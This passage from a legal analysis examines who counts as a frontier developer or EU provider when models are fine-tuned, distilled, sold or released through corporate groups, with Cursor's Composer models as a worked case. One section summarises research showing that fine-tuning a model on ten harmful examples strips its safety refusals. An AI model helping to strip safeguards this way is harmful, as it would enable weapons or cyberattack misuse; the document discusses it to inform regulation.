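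| Compute added (share of original) | EU: provider, if the original compute is known | EU: provider, if it is unknown and can't be estimated | California and New York, cumulative reading | California and New York, own-compute reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (0.05%) | No | No | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| 10^25 (5%) | No | Yes | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| 7 × 10^25 (35%) | Yes | Yes | Frontier developer | Not covered |
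| 1.5 × 10^26 (75%) | Yes | Yes | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

At the same chip prices as before, the four modifications cost about $139,000, $14 million, $97 million and $208 million. If only the modifier's own compute counts, a company that spends $97 million on training is outside both state laws but has the full EU duties for systemic-risk models. SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have classified all four modifications the same way as the EU's one-third rule, because it falls between the compute used in the second and third.

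Which reading applies will matter more as the number of frontier models grows. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Under the cumulative reading, anyone who fine-tunes one of these models becomes a frontier developer.

### Cursor's Composer and Moonshot's Kimi

In March 2026, Cursor released a coding model called Composer 2. Users soon found signs that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and Cursor confirmed this. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which has the same base. According to Cursor's product page, *Composer*, 85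 percent of the compute went into Cursor's own additional training. Build Fast with AI (2026), describing Cursor's chart, divides the other 15 percent equally between Kimi K2 and the further training that turned it into K2.5.

These shares come from Cursor, which had been criticised for not initially crediting Moonshot and had an interest in emphasising its own work. If they are roughly right, Cursor added about three times the base model's compute to make Composer 2 and more than five times to make Composer 2.5. Both exceed the EU threshold of one third, so Cursor is the provider of both models if it offers them in the EU.

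The absolute figures are estimates. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and the rule of six operations applies to the parameters in use. Digital Applied (2026) gives 15.5 trillion tokens for the training of K2, which makes 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.55 × 10^13, or about 3 × 10^24 operations. If this is 7.5 percent of the total, Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10^25 operations, of which Moonshot contributed 6 × 10^24 and Cursor 3.4 × 10^25.

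On these estimates, Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models and Composer 2.5 is well above it. The Commission counts the compute behind reused weights toward the total, but Cursor's own compute would exceed the threshold by itself. Cursor would then have the stricter duties for a model whose original developer never had them, and it couldn't rely on any earlier systemic-risk assessment by Moonshot.

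Cursor's figure may include operations that the Commission wouldn't count in the one-third test. Under the guidelines, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts for models outside the systemic-risk class. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, also uses a lot of compute to generate the attempts. But even a tenth of Cursor's 3.4 × 10^25 operations would exceed the threshold of 2 × 10^24, which is a third of Kimi K2.5's total.

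Neither state law covers Composer 2.5 if the estimate is right, because even the cumulative total is below 10^26. The actual total would have to be two and a half times the estimate to reach that threshold. Cursor supplied 85 percent of the compute, so the dispute over whose compute counts would change the answer only if the total were between 10^26 and about 1.18 × 10^26.

According to Moonshot's statement on Composer 2, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a platform hosted by a third company, Fireworks AI, under a commercial partnership. Cursor is a better candidate than Fireworks for the company that modified the model, although control of the weights can matter. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three phases of further training, mostly on code, before reinforcement learning began. A company that rents out the infrastructure for this training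 is in much the same position as a cloud company that rents out chips.

The consultation draft assumed that few or no modifications reached 3 × 10^24 operations. About a year later, Cursor had apparently exceeded that figure more than tenfold. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also announces a much larger model, which Cursor is training from scratch with SpaceXAI using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's total, it comes to about 4 × 10^26 operations, enough for a frontier model in both states. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) puts Cursor's annualised revenue near $2.6 billion, so if Cursor is a frontier developer, it would probably count as a large one on its own revenue. Since the new model doesn't start from another company's weights, whether Cursor is its frontier developer depends on who trained the model or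 initiated its training.

### Distillation

In distillation, a company trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student usually has its own parameters, so it is a new model rather than a modified version of the teacher. It may have many of the teacher's abilities at a fraction of the training compute.

New York's original bill counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself. An early text on the New York State Senate's site defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The version that Hochul first signed set a $5 million minimum, which buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations at the chip prices used here, so it covered distilled models trained with less than 4 percent of the compute in its main threshold.

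As Cooley notes, the 2026 amendment removed New York's rule on distillation, and SB 53 never had one. The compute clause would be hard to apply to distillation because it counts changes to "a preceding foundation model", and a student model with its own parameters isn't a changed version of its teacher. A New York court would also notice that the legislature had deleted the words that would have covered distillation. The answer could be different if a company cuts down the teacher's own weights and trains what remains on the teacher's outputs, because that changes an existing model.

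A lab that trains a large teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer under SB 53 even if it releases only a small student model, though it avoids the transparency report for the student. Curl's warning that a developer could avoid SB 53 this way is therefore only partly right. A company that distils somebody else's model can avoid both state laws entirely. Curl suggests that the Department of Technology may need to count the teacher's compute, but he accepts that this would be hard to trace.

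Under the Commission guidelines, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total, but the compute used to generate private training data does. Suppose a company uses a teacher with one trillion parameters to generate ten trillion tokens of private training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this takes 2 × 10^25 operations. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on the data takes only 6 × 10^24. The student's total is 2.6 × 10^25, and it is presumed to be a systemic-risk model mainly because of the compute used to generate its training data. If the same data had been public, that compute wouldn't count, and the student would be below the threshold at 6 × 10^24.

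The one-third rule doesn't apply to such a student model, because the company hasn't modified another provider's model. If the company releases the student in the EU under its own name, it is an ordinary provider and has the duties for the whole model.

### Cheap changes that matter

Compute thresholds assume that bigger changes to a model need more computing power, so they can miss some of the most worrying changes, which need very little. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, using too little computing power for any plausible threshold to catch. The model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests that it had been trained to refuse.

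Cheap changes can also add abilities. Davidson and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), reviewed techniques for improving finished models, such as fine-tuning and teaching them to use tools. Most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. A company could therefore change another company's model substantially while staying far below the EU's threshold.

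Compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms become more efficient. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at about 16 months. At that rate, in four years developers could use about 1.25 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 today. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), a set of comments on a draft report to California's government, lists distillation alongside efficiency gains as a reason compute thresholds may become obsolete.

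Compute is usually defended on practical grounds, because a modifier can estimate it before starting work but may not know what the modified model can do until the work is finished. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), accept that modifiers can undermine rules on the original developers by improving a model's capabilities or weakening its safeguards. But they warn that regulating modifiers directly could be difficult and could stifle innovation, because modifiers are so numerous and varied. They expect rules requiring the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification to be necessary, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. They think direct rules for modifiers may also be justified where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

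The EU's rule fits this approach fairly well. The Commission justifies the stricter duties for large modifications partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. This implies that the original provider of a systemic-risk model should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including cheap attempts to remove its safeguards. That works for a lab that controls access to its model. It works less well once a lab has published the weights, because the lab can assess what others might do with them but can't stop them. It doesn't work at all when the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold, because its provider has no duty to assess such risks.

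The cumulative reading of the state laws is the only test that would cover a change to a frontier model costing twenty cents, but it would also cover every harmless change. It would do little about the people who cause the most concern, because someone who removes a model's safeguards to get help with a weapon won't publish the required transparency report.

The more useful target is a legitimate company that makes a change that takes little compute but has serious effects, such as a security firm that fine-tunes a model to find and exploit software flaws. The Commission has some room to cover such companies because its underlying test is whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using a third of the original model's training compute is only a sign of that. The Commission could announce that certain changes to a systemic-risk model, such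 as removing its safeguards against cyberattacks, count as significant however little compute they take. Companies would then need to test their modified models to know whether they were providers, a burden the compute threshold was meant to spare them.

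## Models trained by one company in a group and released by another

Both state laws require a transparency report from a frontier developer that deploys a frontier model, but a corporate group can train a model in one company and release it through another. If LabCo trains the model and ProductCo releases it, each can argue that it meets only one of the two conditions for the report. The EU's definition of a provider leaves room for a similar argument, since it depends on both who developed a model and who released it.

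A group might divide the work in several ways. LabCo may train the model and ProductCo may sell it. An American parent may train it and offer it in the EU through an Irish subsidiary. Or ProductCo may fine-tune LabCo's model before selling it. In each case below, the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the group had revenues of $3 billion last year, and the RAISE Act is in force.

### "Deploy" and the undefined "third party"

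The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a "third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a third party the model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) has the same wording. Neither act defines "third party".

Suppose LabCo copies the finished model to ProductCo's servers on 1 March, and ProductCo opens it to customers on 1 June. If ProductCo is a third party, LabCo deployed the model on 1 March and had to publish its report by then. If ProductCo isn't a third party, the transfer was not a deployment. ProductCo deploys the model on 1 June, but it isn't a frontier developer because it has trained nothing, so it doesn't have to publish a report. If LabCo never deploys the model itself, customers would be using a frontier model that nobody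 had to report on.

Both acts require a frontier developer to publish the report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new model. They don't expressly name who deploys it, but the natural reading is that the developer does. Reading the duty to cover a release by anyone would avoid the problem, but it goes too far, because LabCo would then owe a report if a thief stole the weights and put them online.

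There is a good argument that ProductCo is a third party. It is a separate legal person, and both acts treat it as one by defining an affiliate as a "person" connected to another. The legislatures combined the companies in a group for the revenue test, but they did not exclude affiliates from "third party".

However, both acts also use "third party" for outside assessors. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its transparency report must state how far third-party evaluators were involved. Courts generally presume that a term has one meaning throughout a statute, so if a sister company is a third party, LabCo could have ProductCo check the model and present the result as a third-party evaluation. California's consumer privacy law defines "third party" and treats some companies that share control, a brand and customer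 data as one business, but SB 53 doesn't use that definition.

Treating every sister company as a third party would also have odd results for unreleased models. If ParentCo's accountants started using LabCo's new model to draft their reports, LabCo would have deployed it and would have to publish a transparency report, including a release date, about a model that nobody outside the group could use. Both states let large developers report on internal use confidentially, which suggests that the legislatures didn't expect such use to trigger a public report.

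"Third party" therefore probably means someone outside the group. This reading fits the rest of the wording, but it also creates the gap unless LabCo can deploy a model through ProductCo.

### Purpose, agency and attribution

ProductCo's customers are third parties under any interpretation, and the definition of "deploy" doesn't require LabCo to deal with them directly. LabCo gave ProductCo the model so that ProductCo could sell it. In ordinary English, LabCo has made the model available to those customers, much as a publisher makes a book available to readers through a shop. On this reading, LabCo deploys the model on 1 June, and its report is due by the day the public gets access.

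LabCo could object that the definition of "affiliate" includes the words "directly or indirectly" and the definition of "deploy" doesn't. It could also point out that the current New York act lacks the word "foreseeably". New York's original bill defined deploying to include making a model "foreseeably available to one or more third parties", which would plainly have covered a lab that supplies a seller. But New York replaced the whole definition with California's, so the missing word is weak evidence that anyone meant to exempt sales through affiliates.

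SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Its findings state that mandatory reporting by frontier developers is needed to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information". A California State Assembly analysis describes the bill as requiring developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A group could defeat that aim by employing its sales staff through another company. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court read a law on toxic chemicals in drinking water broadly because it protected the public, even though violations carried civil penalties.

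A statute's purpose can help a court choose between two plausible meanings of its words, and "make available" can plausibly have the wider meaning. But a court can't use purpose to treat ProductCo as a frontier developer, because no reading of "trained, or initiated the training of" covers a company that only sells the model.

An agent acts on another person's behalf and under that person's control, and the law treats the agent's authorised acts as that person's own. If ProductCo signs up customers in LabCo's name and takes a commission, LabCo itself has made the model available to them. If ProductCo instead buys access from LabCo and resells it on its own account, it is acting as a distributor rather than an agent. Common ownership alone doesn't make sister companies each other's agents.

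If ProductCo instead ordered LabCo to train the model, paid for the training run and decided the run's size, ProductCo arguably initiated the training. It would then be a frontier developer that also deploys the model, so the gap would disappear.

In New York, LabCo and ProductCo can count as one "person", a group acting in concert, if they follow a common plan to train a model and sell it. The group would then have trained a frontier model and deployed it to customers, so it would have to file the report. California's law has no phrase about groups acting in concert. Its rule that the singular includes the plural is a weaker basis for treating the companies as one developer here than when two labs share a training run, because ProductCo has done no training to combine with LabCo's.

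ParentCo's role may close the gap in either state. If ParentCo ordered the training run, it is probably a frontier developer too, and because it controls ProductCo, a court could more easily treat ProductCo's sales as ParentCo's. The gap is therefore most likely to remain when ParentCo had no part in the training and LabCo has no control over the sales.

Even then, LabCo's defence works only if ProductCo counts as an insider when it receives the model and an outsider when it sells it. A court would probably reject that and hold that LabCo deploys the model when customers get it. I am fairly confident of this result under New York's wording, but less so in California, where the text gives LabCo a respectable argument.

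LabCo also has little to gain from testing the point, because the basic report has only seven short items, which a developer may include in a larger document such as a system card. But both acts require a frontier developer to publish the report on its own website. If only ProductCo has a public site and the report appears there, LabCo has arguably not complied. The penalty depends on severity, though, and a court would hardly treat this as a serious breach.

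### Duties that don't depend on deployment

The gap affects only the transparency report. A large frontier developer must have a safety framework whether or not it deploys a model, so LabCo needs one even if every sale goes through ProductCo.

The framework has to cover the risks from those sales too. Both acts define catastrophic risk in terms of a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. If a customer of ProductCo used the model to help make a weapon, LabCo's development of the model would have contributed to the harm, even if LabCo had deployed nothing.

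In its framework, LabCo must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". ProductCo's sales aren't internal use, so if they weren't a deployment by LabCo either, the framework would not have to provide for a review before the model's public launch. It is hard to believe that either legislature wanted a review before extensive use by a lab's own staff but none before a release to millions of customers, which is another reason to treat the launch as LabCo's deployment.

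The duty to send the state summaries of assessments of risk from internal use doesn't depend on deployment either. If "third party" means someone outside the group, use by ProductCo's or ParentCo's staff is presumably internal use, and LabCo should cover it in the summaries.

LabCo is also responsible for incident reports, since a frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models". But ProductCo deals with the customers and will often hear about incidents first. Suppose its support desk learns on 1 May that a customer lost control of the model and someone was injured, and LabCo finds out on 20 May. California allows 15 days from discovery, so the deadline is 4 June if only LabCo's knowledge counts and 16 May if ProductCo's does too. In the text on Public.Law, New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or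 learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so the corresponding deadlines are about 23 May and 4 May.

Agency matters here as well, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its agent learns in the course of its work. If ProductCo is an independent reseller, LabCo can argue that its time to report started on 20 May. But a large developer's framework must explain how the developer identifies incidents, and one with no channel for reports from the company that handles all the customers would look inadequate. ProductCo can also report an incident itself, because the state portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* accepts reports from the public as well as frontier developers. That report wouldn't clearly fulfil LabCo's duty, though.

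The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk leaves a smaller gap. It applies to frontier developers, but ProductCo probably writes most of the advertising. If ProductCo falsely claims that outside experts found the model incapable of helping with weapons, it doesn't violate either act unless its statement counts as LabCo's. General consumer law might still apply.

### New York's "operate" and "any person"

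New York's filing rule covers more activities than its transparency report rule. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. If LabCo trains its model in New York, it has to file, even if another company sells the model.

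The act doesn't define "operate", which ordinarily means to run something. A lab that runs a model in its New York office for its own researchers operates it there, so it must file even if it never releases the model. If LabCo trains a model in Texas and ProductCo sells it in Manhattan, LabCo's duty to file may depend on who runs the servers that answer ProductCo's customers. If LabCo runs them, it operates the model, arguably partly in New York even if the servers are in Texas. If ProductCo runs them, LabCo neither develops nor operates the model in New York, so it must file only if it deploys the model through ProductCo.

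The regulator might try to penalise ProductCo instead. The penalty clause applies to "any person" that develops, deploys or operates "a large frontier model" partly in New York "without a current disclosure filed with the office as required by this section", and ProductCo is a person that deploys the model. The act doesn't define "large frontier model", but it could mean a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer. On that reading, ProductCo could owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for selling LabCo's model when LabCo had not filed.

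The contrast with the act's main penalty section supports the regulator's case. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) limits those penalties to a "large frontier developer", so the drafters named the narrower class when they meant only that class.

But the penalty probably doesn't apply to ProductCo. The rest of the clause penalises a person who submits false information in "its disclosure", and the daily penalty runs while "the entity fails to file a disclosure as required by this section". Only large frontier developers have to file, and only they owe the assessments that the clause lets the regulator recover. A court would also hesitate to penalise a company under a term that the act never explains. Until the regulator issues a rule or a court decides, the regulator could still argue that ProductCo is liable. ProductCo can avoid the risk by checking that LabCo appears on the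 regulator's published list of developers that have filed.

New York's original bill did not have this gap. In the early print on the New York State Senate's site, deploying meant "to use a frontier model" or to make it foreseeably available to third parties, with exceptions for training, evaluation and compliance with the law. Under that definition, LabCo would have deployed its model as soon as its own engineers used it for ordinary work, such as writing billing software, whatever ProductCo's status.

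The change matters less than it would have under the original bill, which required most large developers to have a written safety protocol before they deployed a model. A narrow definition of "deploy" would have weakened that central duty. The framework that replaced the protocol doesn't depend on deployment.

### The EU provider when a sister company sells

The EU's definition of a provider, read literally, could also leave LabCo's model without a provider, because LabCo developed the model but didn't release it under its own name, while ProductCo released it under its own name but didn't develop it or have it developed.

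The European Commission's guidelines avoid this result. As in the PhoneMind example, a company that develops a model and first supplies it to another company on the EU market is the provider, regardless of whose brand the model carries. LabCo is therefore the provider of the model, while ProductCo may be the provider of the chatbot or other AI system it builds with the model.

The guidelines don't specify whether this rule applies between two companies with the same owner, but it probably does. The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, for the meaning of "placing on the market". The Blue Guide describes an offer or agreement between two or more legal or natural persons. LabCo and ProductCo are separate legal persons, so they can make such an agreement with each other. If they counted as a single company, the model would reach the market when ProductCo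 launched it, and somebody would still have to decide which company was the provider.

If ProductCo commissions the model from LabCo, however, ProductCo is the provider, like any company that commissions a model and releases it under its own name. If ParentCo instead commissioned the model and supplied it to ProductCo, ParentCo would be the provider, because the rule on supplying another company also covers a supplier that had someone else develop the model.

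Article 3(3) doesn't expressly rule out two providers for one model, but nearly all the examples in the guidelines have a single provider. The Commission would probably treat only one company as the provider here too. A group can make its position clearer by recording, before training starts, which company the work is for.

Article 3(68) of the AI Act defines a downstream provider as the provider of an AI system that integrates a model, whether the model is "provided by themselves and vertically integrated or provided by another entity" under a contract. ProductCo is a downstream provider either way. "By themselves" suggests that vertical integration means one company supplying both the model and the system, which would make LabCo "another entity". But this wording doesn't settle how the Act treats groups, because the definition concerns providers of systems and presupposes that the model's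 provider has already been identified.

The classification does have one practical effect. A model provider must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. If LabCo and ProductCo are separate providers, LabCo owes ProductCo the same documentation it would owe an unrelated company.

### An American parent and its Irish subsidiary

In the second case, ParentCo trains the model in California, and its wholly owned Irish subsidiary sells the model only to customers in the EU. ParentCo is a large frontier developer under SB 53. It must publish the framework and file the incident reports, and it almost certainly must publish the transparency report too. Unlike LabCo, which has no power over ProductCo, ParentCo controls the company that sells its model, so it would struggle to argue that it had no part in the sales.

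The customers' location probably doesn't exempt ParentCo from SB 53 either. The law's definition of "deploy" has no geographical limit, and if a company in California fails to publish a report, that failure occurs in California. New York's act, by contrast, would apply only if someone developed, deployed or operated the model at least partly in New York.

Under the EU AI Act, ParentCo is the provider if it developed the model on its own account and supplied it in the EU to the Irish company. This applies even though ParentCo is American, because Article 2, in the text published by Osborne Clarke, covers providers "established or located within the Union or in a third country".

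As with the translation headsets, if the Irish company builds the model into a chatbot or another system, ParentCo is still the provider unless it clearly excluded the EU. This applies even if ParentCo supplied the model in California, where the two companies signed their contract and where the servers are. An exclusion would not be credible, because ParentCo's own subsidiary sells in the EU with its approval.

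A group that wants an EU company to be the provider can arrange it more directly by having the Irish company commission the model, take ownership of it and release it under its own name. The Irish company would then need no authorised representative, because it is already in the EU. But the commission has to be real. If the Irish company has ten sales staff and signs a development contract after the training has finished, it has not had the model developed. The Irish company would also need detailed information from ParentCo to assess the model's risks.

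If ParentCo remains the provider, it can appoint the Irish company as its authorised representative even though that company sells the model. The arrangement is awkward because the Irish company's directors would have to report the parent that appointed them if they believed it was breaking the Act.

### When ProductCo fine-tunes the model

In the third case, ProductCo fine-tunes LabCo's model with 10^25 operations and sells only the modified version. ProductCo is not a frontier developer under the own-compute reading of the state laws, which is the better reading. It would be one under the cumulative reading, and that would close the gap because ProductCo also deploys the model.

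If ProductCo fine-tunes the model, LabCo could also argue that, even if ProductCo is a third party, LabCo supplied the model for the primary purpose of "developing" it, which the definition of "deploy" excludes. But the same definition lists "modification" among the uses that do count. The distinction probably depends on whether ProductCo is finishing the model for LabCo, which is development, or adapting it for its own product, which is modification. In the second case, the primary purpose of the transfer is a sale. LabCo also continues to make the model available after the fine-tuning ends, when development can no longer be the purpose.

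LabCo may already have released the original model and published a report on it. Both acts require a new report for a "substantially modified version", and LabCo's framework must explain how it decides when a model has changed that much. Suppose ProductCo's fine-tuning makes the model far better at planning biology experiments. If ProductCo did the work for LabCo, LabCo should publish a new report. If ProductCo did it for itself, it is hard to identify anyone who must publish one under California's act. New York could again treat the two companies as a group acting in concert.

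The EU explicitly covers work that one company does for another. The European Commission treats later development "performed by the provider or on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model's lifecycle. The one-third rule applies only to a downstream modifier that is "distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf". Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that under the consultation draft, even a provider's own modifications could have created a new model.

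ProductCo is distinct from LabCo because it is a separate legal person. Common ownership alone doesn't establish whether ProductCo acts on LabCo's behalf. It does so if LabCo requests the changes, pays for them and owns the resulting weights. ProductCo acts for itself if it makes the changes for its own customers and keeps the modified weights.

If ParentCo instructs ProductCo to fine-tune the model, ProductCo is acting on behalf of ParentCo, which isn't the provider. The Commission could argue that LabCo agreed to the work and benefits from it, but the guidelines' wording fits a direct arrangement between LabCo and ProductCo much better.

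Whether ProductCo modifies the model on LabCo's behalf can matter more below the one-third threshold than above it. If ProductCo adds 10^25 operations on LabCo's behalf, LabCo must update its documentation, include the new data in its training-data summary and assess any new systemic risk. If ProductCo does the same work for itself, it is not a provider, and nobody has to document the change. Above the threshold, one of the companies has duties either way. If ProductCo adds 8 × 10^25 operations, or 40 percent of the original compute, on LabCo's behalf, LabCo is responsible. Otherwise, ProductCo becomes the provider of the modified version.

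A group could exploit this by having ProductCo make large changes on its own account while staying just under a third of the original compute. Adding 6 × 10^25 operations, or 30 percent of the original compute, would cost about $83 million at the chip prices used earlier. The Commission could respond that ProductCo was acting for LabCo, or that the change was significant despite falling below the indicative threshold. It would need evidence from inside the group for the first argument and tests of the model for the second.

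The rule can also move a model into the stricter class. If LabCo trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and ProductCo adds 2 × 10^24 on LabCo's behalf, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and LabCo's model is presumed to carry systemic risk. If ProductCo does the same work on its own behalf, LabCo's total stays at 9 × 10^24.

### What Article 75 changes

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act assume that companies in one group can be separate providers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote Article 75 to give the AI Office exclusive supervision of most AI systems whose provider belongs to the same undertaking as the model's provider. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the change starts to apply.

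If LabCo is the provider of the model and ProductCo is the provider of a chatbot built on it, the AI Office supervises both. If ProductCo were outside LabCo's group, a national authority would normally supervise the chatbot. The amendment also covers companies that use the system, but only if they belong to the same undertaking. If ProductCo sells a recruitment tool built on LabCo's model, the AI Office supervises ParentCo's use of it, while a national authority supervises its use by an unrelated employer.

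CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes the rule as covering providers in "the same corporate group", which is usually right but not exact. Companies form one undertaking only if they act as a single economic unit. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), a competition case, the Court of Justice presumed that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary do so. ParentCo owns all of LabCo and ProductCo, so all three would presumably be one undertaking if the AI Act uses the term in the same way. A company in which ParentCo held 55 percent might be in the group but outside the undertaking.

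The AI Office's exclusive role has exceptions, including systems related to critical infrastructure or to products under certain EU safety laws, and some systems that banks, police or border authorities provide. If ProductCo built LabCo's model into a medical device, national authorities would supervise the device, but the AI Office would still supervise the model and LabCo would still be the model's provider.

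### Who owes what

The table assumes that the original developer built the model for itself, that ProductCo used 10^25 operations to fine-tune it for its own business, and that the RAISE Act applies to the model. For the EU, the framework column shows who must assess and reduce systemic risk, and the release column shows who must provide the documentation and training-data summary.

| Case | Law | Framework | Release report | Incident report |
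|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabCo trains, ProductCo sells | California | LabCo | Probably LabCo; nobody if ProductCo's sales don't count as LabCo's deployment | LabCo |
| LabCo trains, ProductCo sells | New York | LabCo | LabCo, alone or as a group with ProductCo | LabCo |
| LabCo trains, ProductCo sells | EU | LabCo | LabCo | LabCo |
| American parent trains, Irish subsidiary sells | California | Parent | Almost certainly the parent | Parent |
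| American parent trains, Irish subsidiary sells | New York | Parent | Almost certainly the parent | Parent |
| American parent trains, Irish subsidiary sells | EU | Parent | Parent | Parent |
| ProductCo fine-tunes, then sells | California | LabCo | Probably LabCo for the original model; probably nobody for ProductCo's changes | LabCo, though it could dispute incidents that the changes caused |
| ProductCo fine-tunes, then sells | New York | LabCo | LabCo for the original model; the two companies as a group for the changes, if they acted in concert | LabCo, or the two companies as a group |
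| ProductCo fine-tunes, then sells | EU | LabCo, for the original model | LabCo for the original model; nobody for the changes | LabCo, for the original model |

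## Sales, restructurings and the liability of parent companies

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025, had a rule for the sale of a frontier model. If a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in the model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the buyer would "be considered the large developer" from then on. The 2026 amendment replaced the whole article and left this rule out. SB 53 has no such rule either.

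Under the old rule, a lab that sold its model but kept even a licence to use it in its own research would have stayed the large developer. The rule applied to any "person" who sold a model, although Baker McKenzie (2025) presents it as a limit on the exemption for universities, which comes before it in the same paragraph of the act. The rule would have limited that exemption, because a company that bought a model from Columbia would have taken on duties that Columbia never had.

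### Selling a model

Suppose LabCo trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, then sells it to BuyCo, an unrelated company that has never trained a model. Under the current definitions in California and New York, LabCo is still a frontier developer after the sale because it "has trained" a frontier model, and buying the model doesn't make BuyCo one. BuyCo can release the model to millions of people without having to produce a transparency report, a safety framework or an incident report.

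The sale itself probably gives LabCo one duty, which is to publish its transparency report by the day the sale closes, unless it has already done so. LabCo is making the model available to BuyCo, a third party on any reading, for use, modification and copying, and both acts define that as deployment. The report would describe the uses LabCo intended, which may have little to do with BuyCo's plans.

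It is harder to determine who must report incidents that happen after the sale. A frontier developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", and LabCo could argue that a model it has sold is no longer its own. The state could reply that "its" refers to the models a developer trained, which fits the rest of the definition. Even if the state is right, LabCo might never learn of an incident, because BuyCo has the customers.

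If BuyCo already has a frontier model of its own, however, it is a frontier developer. It probably has to publish a report when it releases LabCo's model, just as it would for a rival's model that it had substantially modified.

The disclosure statement is the only part of New York's current act that deals with a sale. According to the New York State Senate's text of section 1428, a large frontier developer must renew the statement "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". But in the simplest sale, the rule may not require either company to renew it. BuyCo isn't a frontier developer, and if LabCo has no other frontier model and no longer runs the one it sold, LabCo isn't doing anything in New York that requires a current statement. The rule works better when a model moves between companies in the same group, or when the seller keeps running it for the buyer.

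The same section uses the undefined term "such owner" three times for the company that files. The drafters may have assumed that a model's developer and owner would always be the same company. The regulator could cite the phrase to demand a filing from BuyCo, but the section's first sentence imposes the duty only on large frontier developers.

In the EU, LabCo is the provider if it placed the model on the market before the sale. Under the wording of Article 3(3), BuyCo isn't a provider, because it neither developed the model nor had it developed. If LabCo had never released the model and BuyCo is a European company, the sale is probably the first supply in the EU, which also makes LabCo the provider. LabCo could then be responsible for updating the documentation of a model it no longer has. The Commission would probably rather deal with BuyCo, but its guidelines give no example of an outright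 sale.

### Asset sales, share sales and mergers

If BuyCo instead buys all of LabCo's shares, LabCo still exists and is still the developer. BuyCo becomes its parent, so BuyCo's revenue now counts toward the $500 million test.

Under the company law of Delaware, California and New York, a company that survives a merger takes over the property, debts and duties of the company that disappears into it. If LabCo merges into BuyCo, the best reading is that BuyCo becomes the frontier developer. A court would be unlikely to accept the objection that "has trained" describes a past event and isn't a debt that BuyCo can inherit, since any lab could then shed its duties by merging into an empty company.

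| Deal | Frontier developer afterwards | EU provider, if the model was already on the market | Who answers for LabCo's earlier breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuyCo buys only the model | LabCo | LabCo, on the Act's wording | LabCo |
| BuyCo buys LabCo's shares | LabCo | LabCo | LabCo |
| LabCo merges into BuyCo | BuyCo, as successor | BuyCo, as successor | BuyCo |

A company that buys only assets does not normally take on the seller's liabilities. The California Supreme Court listed the traditional exceptions in *Ray v. Alad* (1977), and New York's are much the same. The buyer is liable if it agreed to be, if the deal is in effect a merger, if the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or if the parties made the sale to escape the seller's debts. If BuyCo pays in its own shares, takes over LabCo's researchers, managers and customers, and LabCo then dissolves, BuyCo would probably have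 to pay penalties for reports that LabCo failed to publish before the sale. Courts have not tested whether these exceptions would also make BuyCo the developer from then on.

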